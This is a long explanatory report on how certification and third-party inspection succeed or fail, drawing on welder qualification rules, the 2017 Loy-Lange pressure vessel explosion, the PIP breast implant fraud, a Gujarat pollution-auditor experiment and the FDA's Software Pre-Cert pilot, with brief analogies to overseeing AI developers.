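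These limits waste time for good welders, who may have to prove the same skill to each new employer. The limits also stop a new employer from relying on a test it didn't see. But a welder whose qualification one firm has revoked can take a fresh test at another, and Section IX has no public register where the second firm could look up the revocation.

### The mark on the weld

Each employer gives each of its welders an identifying number, letter or symbol. Another user of the welding forum, 99205 (2011), quotes ASME's rules for new pressure vessels, which require welders to stamp this mark beside their welds at least every three feet on steel plate 1/4 inch thick or more. Instead of having welds stamped, the manufacturer can keep a record of who worked on each joint, which it must make available to the inspector.

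Keeping a record of who made each weld is sometimes safer than stamping the joint, because letters punched into steel leave small notches where cracks can start. eCFR's *Qualification, general* requires a welder's symbol on certain joints in ships' piping, but forbids punching it in where the pressure is above 600 pounds per square inch or the temperature is above 750 °F. Ink or a label would not notch the pipe, but might not last as long.

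If the hospital's inspector finds a crack in the new plate's upper seam, the contractor can use the mark to look up in its file who made the weld, which procedure that person used and whether their qualification was current. It can then examine the same welder's other joints and compare them with joints that other welders made using the same procedure. The welder is the likely cause if only their joints have cracked, but the contractor should suspect the procedure or the steel if everyone's have. Without the marks, it would have to examine far more welds to find this out.

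Each employer assigns its own welders' symbols, so two companies can use the same one for different people. If, years later, the contractor has closed and nobody has kept its files, the letters on the boiler no longer identify anyone. A mark also can't show that a weld is sound, and someone other than the welder may be responsible for a defect. The supervisor may have assigned the wrong procedure, or storeroom staff may have issued damp electrodes.

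### Welding operators

Section IX classes people who run welding machines separately, as welding operators. A welder guides the torch by hand, even if a motor feeds the wire. An operator sets up equipment that holds and moves the torch. In machine welding, the operator watches the arc and adjusts the controls, while automatic welding equipment works without someone constantly watching and adjusting it.

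The operator's test measures whether the person can set up and control the equipment well enough to produce a sound weld, and depends much less on a steady hand. For machine welding, the essential variables include whether the operator sees the arc directly or through a camera, and whether the equipment follows the joint automatically. An operator who qualified with automatic joint tracking needs another test before working without it, because the operator then has to keep the weld on the joint. The same concern could apply to engineers who oversee automated AI training.

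Until the 2025 edition, Section IX set thickness limits on a welder's qualification for overlay but held operators only to the limits in the written procedure. It now applies the same table to both, as Sperko notes.

ASME requires operators of fully automatic welding machines to pass a personal test. The Coast Guard's rule differs: eCFR's *Qualifications and production tests* exempts these operators, although the welding procedure must still pass. The exemption makes sense if the machine produces the same weld whoever starts it. ASME's rule is safer where the operator still has to line up the parts, load the right wire and notice when something has gone wrong.

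## The Loy-Lange explosion: a bad repair by a certified company

In November 2012 Kickham Boiler and Engineering, which held an R certificate, patched a leaking pressure vessel at the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis, Missouri. The vessel burst on 3 April 2017 and killed four people. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022). The Board, a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone.

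Loy-Lange used steam to heat paper for making corrugated cardboard. The vessel, which the company added in 1997, collected hot water returning from the machines, mixed it with fresh water and fed it to the steam generators. It was an upright steel cylinder 30 inches across and about 17 feet tall. A domed piece of steel, called a head, closed each end. The steel was a quarter of an inch thick, with no extra thickness to allow for corrosion.

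The water inside was normally at about 330°F, and only the pressure kept it liquid. When the bottom head failed, the pressure dropped and the water flashed into steam. The blast killed one of Loy-Lange's engineers and critically injured another worker, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Loy Lange Box Company Pressure Vessel Explosion* page. The vessel, which weighed about 2,000 pounds, flew for about ten seconds before crashing through the roof of a healthcare linen company some 520 feet away, where it killed three people.

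### The patch

When Loy-Lange's engineers found the bottom head leaking in 2012, the company asked Kickham for an emergency repair. Kickham understood that to mean the work was needed immediately, and the steam system was running again the following Monday.

Kickham's workers cut the bottom head off the cylinder to see inside. They found corrosion pits near the centre, cut out a circle of steel and welded in a new quarter-inch plate. Kickham did not make domed heads, and instead of buying one it bent a plate to fit the hole. The repair left a ring of the original steel between the new plate and the cylinder.

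The trade calls this a flush patch, because the new plate sits level with the metal around it. Under the 2011 edition of the NBIC, which applied to the job, repair companies had to remove defective material until they reached sound material. The safety of the repair therefore depended on correctly judging where the sound steel began.

Kickham decided by eye and with a tape measure. One of its employees told investigators that the pits were obvious, that the old steel matched the new plate, and that a worker could feel the slightest difference in thickness between two pieces. Nobody used an ultrasonic gauge, which measures steel's thickness from one side.

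A tape measure was a poor tool for checking the steel's thickness. The vessel needed steel at least 0.2204 inch thick, and the original steel was nominally 0.250 inch. The difference is about 0.03 inch, or half the smallest division on many American tape measures. But the ring was probably much thinner than the minimum in places, and the difference in thickness should have been visible beside the new plate. Kickham's workers may have measured only where the ring was still thick. The Safety Board does not explain how they missed the thin areas.

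Its measurements show how little steel was left:

| Steel | Thickness in inches |
|---|---|
| Original steel and new plate, nominal | 0.250 |
| Minimum the vessel needed | 0.2204 |
| Old ring at a thin spot in 2012 (estimate) | 0.101 |
| New plate beside the weld in 2017 (average) | 0.216 |
| Old ring beside the weld in 2017 (average) | 0.119 |
| Thinnest point on the fracture in 2017 | 0.012 |

The estimate for 2012 comes from a laboratory that cut through a piece of the ring after the accident. The average thicknesses support it. The new plate lost about 0.034 inch in just over four years. If the ring lost the same amount, it averaged about 0.153 inch thick beside the weld when Kickham finished the job, which was still far too thin.

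The fracture ran all the way round the bottom head, entirely within the old ring. It followed the heat-affected zone, the strip of steel beside a weld that gets hot without melting. The Safety Board blamed corrosion, which had removed 95% of the steel at the thinnest point, rather than bad welding, which can also cause a break in that zone.

The Safety Board made no finding on whether Kickham's welders were qualified. The only comment it reports on a welder's qualifications is about earlier work. In 2004 two managers from Clayton Industries, which designed the vessel and serviced the steam system, told Loy-Lange that a "non-certified welder" had worked on the vessel and advised it to have the weld inspected. After the explosion, investigators found four small weld repairs in the old ring, three that filled thin spots from the inside and one that plugged a hole. The Safety Board doesn't say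 who made them or when, but whoever did must have known that the ring was thin in places.

### What each safeguard did

St. Louis allowed only certified companies to repair pressure vessels, and Kickham met that requirement. The Safety Board concluded that the 2012 repair nevertheless broke the NBIC, because Kickham probably left in place steel that was below the minimum thickness.

The repair inspector, who worked for Kickham's Authorized Inspection Agency, Arise, set no inspection points during the job and saw only the final pressure test. The National Board's rules allowed this. They listed ten duties, including checking the company's certificate, its materials, its welding procedures and its welders' records, but did not require the inspector to set inspection points or to meet the repair company before authorising the work. An inspector could carry out most of the ten duties from the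 job file, without looking at the old steel.

For the pressure test, Kickham and Loy-Lange filled the vessel with water at 110 pounds per square inch. The NBIC required only enough pressure to show that the repair did not leak, and set an upper limit of 225. The test pressure was slightly above the vessel's usual 100 and well below its rated 150. Passing was good evidence that the new weld was watertight, but not that the ring had any thickness to spare. The vessel ran for another four years, so the ring was evidently strong enough on the day of the test, but it could not lose much more steel without failing.

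Kickham and the inspector then signed the R-1 report, which recorded a permanent repair that complied with the code, and Kickham stamped the vessel. The paperwork was now misleading, because anyone who checked it would have concluded that a certified company had fixed the corrosion and an outside inspector had agreed.

In December 2012 Kickham emailed Loy-Lange's plant manager a proposal to replace the entire bottom head and the lowest four feet of the cylinder with steel 3/8 inch thick. A Kickham employee recalled warning Loy-Lange about corrosion in the vessel. The proposal is hard to reconcile with a report, signed only weeks earlier, that the repair was permanent. Kickham may have doubted its own patch or simply wanted more work. Loy-Lange could have had the ring removed by accepting the proposal, but the ring was still there in 2017.

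The city should have been another check. St. Louis had its own boiler rules, which exempted it from Missouri's. Loy-Lange needed a city permit to install the vessel in 1997, and either Loy-Lange or Kickham should have obtained another to repair it in 2012. The city had no record of either permit, so it did not know the vessel existed.

City inspectors could still have noticed it. The vessel stood beside a registered steam generator, which the law required the city to inspect every year. The city inspected Loy-Lange's steam system four times in the vessel's twenty years, most recently in 2010. The office was short of staff and also had to inspect home furnaces, air conditioning and fairground rides. It gave boilers low priority because the law already required a licensed engineer to operate them. One employee called inspecting such sites a "double review", at a time when badly installed furnaces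 were killing people in their homes.

The choice was understandable, but the engineers were licensed to operate boilers, not to inspect or repair them. The city was relying on people who weren't qualified for the work it had stopped doing. A regulator with too few staff could make the same mistake by relying on an AI developer's own safety team.

Loy-Lange's insurer, FM Global, did not inspect the vessel either. It told investigators that it did no boiler inspections at the site because of the city's code. But the code did not forbid insurers to inspect, and FM Global employed 186 inspectors with National Board credentials. Arise, which had accepted the repair, was a separate firm from FM Global.

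Loy-Lange employed three licensed engineers. Each had taken a twelve-month course, trained under a senior engineer and passed the city's examination. On Friday 31 March 2017 they saw water leaking from under the vessel. One took photographs and another called a welding company, which could not come until Monday. Loy-Lange kept the steam system running for the rest of Friday's shift and shut it down for the weekend as usual. An engineer restarted the system at about six on Monday morning, and the vessel burst at about 7:20.

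The engineers had dealt with many leaks before. One told investigators that they wanted this one repaired, but "we weren't freaking out about it at the time". Loy-Lange's managers believed that the engineers were in charge of the steam system and would follow outside contractors' advice, but the contractors had given some of their most important advice to the managers.

### The repair and the corrosion

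Oxygen dissolved in hot water corrodes steel and leaves pits in it. Loy-Lange was supposed to remove the oxygen by heating the water and adding a chemical that reacts with it. The Safety Board found 88 contractor records of water tests at the plant, and 48 of them showed too little of the chemical. Of the 34 records from about 2008 onward, 32 showed too little.

The daily routine probably made the corrosion worse. Every morning the engineers nearly emptied the vessel and refilled it, probably with water that still contained oxygen. The outlet pipe was about a foot and a half above the bottom, so the water below it stayed until somebody opened a drain. This fits the damage, which was severe in the bottom head and slight elsewhere.

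Loy-Lange had several warnings. In 2004 Clayton recommended at least three times that it have the vessel inspected for corrosion. The vessel leaked twice in 2012, and in 2015 Loy-Lange replaced another tank in the system because of repeated leaks. In May 2016 its water-treatment contractor found oxygen pitting in the pipe that led to the vessel and urged the company to reconsider why the oxygen was there. Even so, nobody inspected the vessel while it was in service, according to *Pressure Vessel Steam Explosion at The Loy-Lange Box Company*, a set of slides by the lead investigator (Sahli, 2022). Loy-Lange said the explosion had destroyed its logbook and procedures, so investigators relied largely on interviews and contractors' records.

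The Safety Board named Loy-Lange's failure to control corrosion and Kickham's inadequate repair as causes of the explosion. It listed Arise's acceptance of the repair and gaps in the inspection rules as contributing factors.

By 2017 the new plate averaged 0.216 inch thick beside the weld, slightly below the minimum. So even if Kickham had replaced the whole head with the same quarter-inch steel, corrosion would probably have made the vessel too thin to meet its design within five years. But the steel would have been nearly twice as thick where the vessel broke. The bad repair is therefore the more likely reason the vessel burst when it did, though with the corrosion untreated, no repair could have lasted without regular inspection.

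A surge in pressure may also have contributed. The vessel's relief valve was set to open at 200 pounds per square inch, although the vessel was rated for only 150. A security video shows an unusually large plume of steam above the roof just before the explosion. The Safety Board had too little evidence to decide whether the pressure had risen too high.

### What changed afterwards

Kickham, the repair company, closed in 2016, so the Safety Board could not address a recommendation to it. The Safety Board asked Arise and the National Board to add specific steps to their inspection rules to stop inspectors from accepting bad repairs.

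The National Board had already tightened its rules by then. The 2021 edition required inspectors to choose points where an inspection would give meaningful results, and to inspect there. But the Safety Board objected that an inspector could still accept a repair plan without seeing the damaged vessel.

The National Board's current rules, *NB-263, RCI-1, Rules for Commissioned Inspectors* (2024), became mandatory on 1 July 2025. They require the inspector to verify that the repair company has dealt with defects as the NBIC requires. An inspector who waives an optional hold point must write the reason in a diary, which the inspector's employer keeps for at least five years. The rules still do not expressly require a visit before the work starts, though the inspector must accept the method and extent of the repair in advance.

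The NBIC contains the more direct remedy. The 2025 edition of Part 3 requires a company fitting a flush patch to evaluate the defects and measure the steel next to the patch to confirm that it exceeds the minimum thickness. The company must also inspect the plate's fit before finishing the weld. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) concludes that this measurement would have prevented the bad repair, and says the National Board did more than the Safety Board had asked.

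The changes do much less about the corrosion. The National Board's *National Board Inspection Code Committee Main Session Minutes* (2024) record that the committee unanimously approved the new text on removing defects before patching. At the same meeting, it voted down a proposal to make somebody responsible for addressing the cause of a defect. At the time, the code recommended investigating the cause but did not require it. Members liked the idea but not the wording, and one asked how anybody would enforce it. A supporter said the change would help repair companies whose customers neglect their equipment. Such a rule might have helped Kickham in December 2012. The committee sent the proposal back for more work.

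Specialists have also discussed whether a job like Kickham's should count as a repair at all. Patching a seamless head adds a weld, which can increase the thickness the head needs. The National Board's *National Board Inspection Code Task Group Interpretations Minutes* (2023) describe a very similar job under the 2011 code, without naming Kickham. A draft answer would have classed every such patch as an alteration. The group settled on a weaker answer that leaves this important judgement, too, to the repair company, which is responsible for evaluating the design and deciding whether the patch is a repair or an alteration.

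St. Louis took longer to act. In 2018 it began to require annual inspections by outside agencies. But as of April 2022 it had recorded only 590 inspections in almost four years, for 794 registered boilers and pressure vessels, and its own inspectors came only when owners asked. A new ordinance, passed by 14 votes to 0, took effect on 15 November 2025. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026), the annual inspections must now follow the NBIC, and the inspectors must hold National Board commissions. This should improve the quality of inspections, but it would not by itself have helped at Loy-Lange, because the city cannot send an inspector to an unregistered vessel.

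### A judgement about one job

Kickham misjudged how much old steel to cut out of one vessel. Reviewers of its quality system would have seen this vessel only if they had happened to visit during the job. A welding test would not have caught the mistake either, because in the test the welder joins new steel of known thickness. Of the people involved in accepting the repair, only the inspector could have questioned Kickham's decision, and the inspector did not see the steel before Kickham closed the vessel.

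The new rule on flush patches makes this kind of mistake easier to catch. Repair companies must now measure the steel beside a patch, so reviewers can ask whether a company owns a suitable gauge and check its job files for the readings. But a rule like this helps only with a mistake that somebody has already recognised, and this one came eight years after the deaths.

The explosion does not show how often certified companies do bad repairs. Investigators examined Kickham's patch because the vessel burst, and nobody cuts open working vessels to check what the repair company left inside. The National Board had about 34.9 million pressure vessels on its register in March 2022, but the Safety Board's report does not give the number of repaired vessels or defective repairs. To estimate the rate, inspectors would need to measure a random sample of repaired vessels, including those that have never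 leaked.

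## What quality-system audits catch and miss: PIP breast implants and two studies

Kickham appears to have made an honest mistake, and a thickness gauge would have revealed it. Auditors have a harder job when a company sets out to deceive them. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with silicone not approved for that use for more than seven years. Throughout that time, the German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system.

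### What PIP hired TÜV to check

PIP needed a certificate from a notified body before it could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them in the EU. A notified body is an organisation that a government has designated to assess products against EU rules. Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees.

PIP gave TÜV two jobs, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. The first was to assess the quality system for designing, making and inspecting the implants. TÜV approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The second, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, was to examine the design file, which listed a gel from the American supplier Nusil as the filling. TÜV issued a design certificate in March 2004.

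A boiler contractor faces similar checks when the National Board reviews its manual and when the contractor proves a welding procedure. But an outside inspector must also accept each of most boiler repairs, whereas no outsider had to accept each implant, or even each batch, before PIP sold it.

### How the fraud stayed hidden

The criminal investigation found that PIP began using a different gel in October 2002, the month TÜV renewed its approval. The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants* describes the filling as cheap, industrial-grade silicone.

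A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV inspected PIP about once a year, told its management before each visit, and never took an implant from the production line to analyse what was in it. PIP therefore had time to clear away anything it did not want the auditors to see.

But PIP's accounts showed that its purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during their audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and some of them told investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things an auditor looked at. Comparing the gel bought with the number of implants made would have revealed the problem.

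TÜV argued in court that this comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to separate out the right gel and the right product, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That argument is fair for a small shortfall but much less convincing for a year in which PIP bought none of that gel, because PIP would have needed a very large stock left over from earlier years, which the auditors could have asked to see.

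TÜV also argued that it had no reason to be suspicious. It said the rupture rate for PIP's implants stayed at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. If those figures are right, a regulator that relied on reports of harm would have had no warning for seven years.

The French health products agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. By then TÜV had made 13 inspections without finding a breach of the regulations, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP, la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*.

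The auditors had noticed some problems. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) describes large, recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, incident reporting and complaint handling. The auditors played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The judgment also notes that TÜV's French subsidiary, whose staff carried out or took part in the audits, had grown steadily closer to PIP. So TÜV missed the fraud partly because PIP hid it and partly because the auditors were lenient about the faults they did find.

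About 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP, le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV*. The French agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 other adverse effects. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, and more than 18,000 women in France did so. In May 2016 an appeal court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

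### Whether a certifier must inspect the product

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that German courts had until then rejected every such claim, while the Toulon court had held TÜV liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice therefore asked the European Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

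The European court ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court also saw protecting end users as the purpose of a notified body's work. The European court left national courts to decide whether those users could claim damages, and the German court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

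The ruling gives auditors an incentive to look less carefully, because an auditor with no duty to read the purchase records may never see the evidence that would oblige it to investigate. Whether this reduces its legal risk depends on whether a court counts only the warnings the auditor recognised or also those it missed in records it had open.

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was liable. The Toulon court held it liable in November 2013 and ordered it to provisionally pay €3,000 to each of 1,700 women. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in July 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) summarises this history.

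In 2021 the appeal courts disagreed. TÜV's lawyer, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (2021), cited a January decision from Versailles in the company's favour. In February the Aix court ruled against TÜV and ordered damages for more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May the Paris court also found TÜV liable in a case brought by 2,700 women, though TÜV's lawyer said the court had rejected a large part of the claims.

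The Cour de cassation decided four of the disputes on 25 May 2023. It held that the mismatch between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. TÜV could not use its failure to notice the mismatch as a defence, because its auditors accepted that they had checked the purchasing department's accounts.

The court also overturned parts of the Aix and Paris judgments because of the dates they set for TÜV's responsibility. Aix had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. Paris had held that TÜV had no duty to make a surprise visit until September 2006, although the accounts already showed that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004. After these corrections, TÜV's responsibility seems to start around its audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may therefore have no claim against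 TÜV, even if they contain the same gel as implants from 2006.

The Cour de cassation ruled on TÜV's liability again on 31 January and 5 June 2024. Both times it accepted that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Chambers, 2026) still cites both decisions on this point.

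### What EU law changed

The 1993 directive allowed a notified body to visit without warning but did not generally require it. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended an unannounced audit at least every three years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since May 2021, makes these audits compulsory but sets the minimum at one every five years. The auditors must also test a sample of the devices, or a sample from the production process, to confirm that it matches the approved design.

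For the highest-risk devices, the regulation also requires auditors to compare, where appropriate, the quantity of materials a company has made or bought with the quantity in its finished products. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which should make it harder for auditors and managers to become too close.

Comparing the quantities would probably have caught PIP at a routine audit in 2004 or 2005. It is less useful against a manufacturer that buys the approved material and resells it, or forges the invoices. Laboratory tests are harder to defeat, but under the five-year minimum, PIP could have faced only one surprise audit during the fraud.

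The regulation left the commercial relationship as it was, so manufacturers still choose their notified body and pay it.

### Whether certified workplaces are safer

PIP became notorious because its audits failed, so the case doesn't show how well system audits normally work. To find out, researchers need to compare many certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) did this for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. The standard required a company to have certain processes and procedures, which does not guarantee fewer injuries. The researchers obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies and linked them to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces.

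Certified workplaces had fewer injuries. Certification may lead companies to fix hazards, or companies that are already safe may be more likely to apply. A customer choosing a supplier can use the certificate in either case. But a government considering compulsory certification needs to know which explanation is right, because forcing dangerous companies to get a certificate won't help if it only identifies safe ones.

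The study found evidence of both. Workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. To measure the effect of certification itself, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group over time. Suppose a certified factory went from ten injuries a year to six, while its uncertified match went from ten to seven and a half. The uncertified factory's improvement suggests what would have happened without certification, so the researchers would attribute to certification only the further drop from seven and a half to six, a 20% reduction.

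The researchers estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

These are large effects for a standard about procedures, but matching can account only for characteristics that the researchers could observe. If a new manager who cared about safety both applied for the certificate and repaired the machine guards, the researchers would attribute some of the manager's work to certification. Employers also supply their own injury figures, and a certified company might start recording injuries differently. Better record-keeping would make certification look less effective than it is, while pressure to keep the numbers low would make it look more effective.

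The result probably also depends on what the company wants. Most employers benefit from having fewer injuries, so they have a reason to act on an auditor's findings. PIP benefited from what its auditor was supposed to prevent. An audit that helps a willing company find its weak points may do very little about an unwilling one, and an average across thousands of workplaces would not show the difference.

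### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the problem was the auditors' honesty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether changing the auditors' incentives would make them more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent the results to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

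But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to accuracy.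 The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes. For airborne particles, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just inside the legal limit, which the researchers defined as between 75% and 100% of it:

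| Plants | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Rechecks just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditor, the auditors reported that only 7% of particle readings were above the limit, while rechecks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, but the table's second row suggests that some cheating continued.

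In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Who pays the auditor and whether anyone will check the work seem to matter more than the auditor's character.

Plants also cut their pollution under the new system. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of other plants. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was 203 milligrams per litre for one common measure of organic waste among plants that discharged without further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal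 limit of 30.

Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small breach, but took one of these steps more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. More accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to clean up than they gave the others. A few old-system plants with extreme readings also account for part of the average improvement, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest values.

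Around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the evidence suggests that these included especially dirty plants. Even a good auditor could do nothing about them, as with the unregistered vessel in St. Louis.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at assigned plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if no one rechecked it, and rechecks would have less effect if plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

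Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose one (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). India's national rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central fund for the fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

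### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited company hired the auditor in every audit market they knew of. They point to credit ratings as another example of this arrangement. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

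Assigning auditors has drawbacks. A new auditor may need months to understand a complicated company. The researchers suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would probably include audits of AI companies. A large audit firm may also protect its reputation by refusing to bend the rules for one client, but TÜV had an international reputation to protect and its auditors still played down PIP's faults.

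The Gujarat reform would have solved only part of the problem at PIP. In Gujarat the auditors misled the regulator, often without measuring anything, whereas at PIP the manufacturer misled the auditors. An auditor assigned by the government would have had less reason to excuse the faulty sterilisation and complaint handling, but could still have missed the gel if it announced its visits and tested nothing. A second laboratory that bought a few implants from hospitals each year and analysed them could have caught PIP, regardless of who paid TÜV.

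Boiler repair companies also choose and pay their inspection agencies. The National Board could keep that arrangement and still add rechecks like those in Gujarat, by sending a second inspector to a random sample of accepted repairs. The second inspector could often check a patch with an ultrasonic gauge, without opening the vessel. The first inspector would then have a good reason to measure the steel before accepting a repair, since someone else might measure it the next month.

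## The FDA's attempt to certify software companies instead of products

Each boiler repair is normally inspected even if the company doing it is certified. In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began testing whether certifying a software company could replace some of the review of its products. The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot lasted until September 2022, when the FDA concluded that such a programme was not practical under existing law.

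The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease, as with an app that looks for an irregular heartbeat in readings from a watch. The amount of review depends mainly on risk. The maker of a high-risk device must apply for premarket approval, with evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker files a notification called a 510(k), showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The De Novo pathway is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent.

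Once a device is on sale, its maker must generally make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress set up this system in 1976, with hardware in mind. A software company may want to release an update every few weeks, and some updates correct faults that could hurt patients. If those corrections have to wait for a review, patients use the faulty version for longer.

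### A company appraisal and a lighter product review

The FDA planned to appraise the company first. Mondaq's *FDA Issues a Working Model for Software Precertification* describes an "excellence appraisal" that would judge the company on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. The appraisal covered twelve areas of the company's work, including leadership, risk management, outsourcing, testing and control of changes. A boiler repairer's quality manual covers some of the same areas, but the FDA also wanted figures on how well the company's processes worked, such as the number of defects found in its software.

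The FDA would then decide how much review each of the company's products needed, based on the product's risk and the company's level of precertification. In an early outline, the FDA's *Software Precertification Program Model*, lower-risk software and certain modifications could go straight on sale, while other products would get a streamlined review. After release, the company would monitor how each product performed in real use, and the FDA would have access to the data.

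Part of every application describes how the company writes and tests software, and much of that is the same for all its products. The FDA hoped to avoid repetition by examining the shared material once.

More than 100 companies applied to take part, according to Pharmaceutical Executive, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

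### What the FDA found

The FDA first tried the method on software it had already assessed. Its reviewers assessed the software again, using a summary of the company appraisal in place of some of the usual documents. They generally reported that they could reach a decision this way, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Digital Health Lessons Learned So Far from FDA's Test Phase*.

In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA explained that summaries of a company's appraisal worked only if they were very short or very detailed. A reviewer could accept a plain statement that the company was precertified, or study the whole appraisal in depth. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers with no first-hand experience of an appraisal. So the appraisal saved reviewers much work only if they were willing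 to trust the result without seeing the evidence.

For the second test, the FDA planned to use new De Novo requests from volunteers. It would review each product as usual, then compare its decision with one based on a mock application built from the appraisal and the streamlined review. The mock application could not affect whether the product went on sale. The FDA had few products to test because it could use only De Novo requests from nine companies.

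The De Novo pathway caused another problem. When the FDA authorises a device this way, it creates a new category with set conditions, and other companies can then sell equivalent devices under the same conditions. Conditions designed for a precertified company's app would therefore also have applied to a competitor's equivalent app, even if nobody had appraised the competitor.

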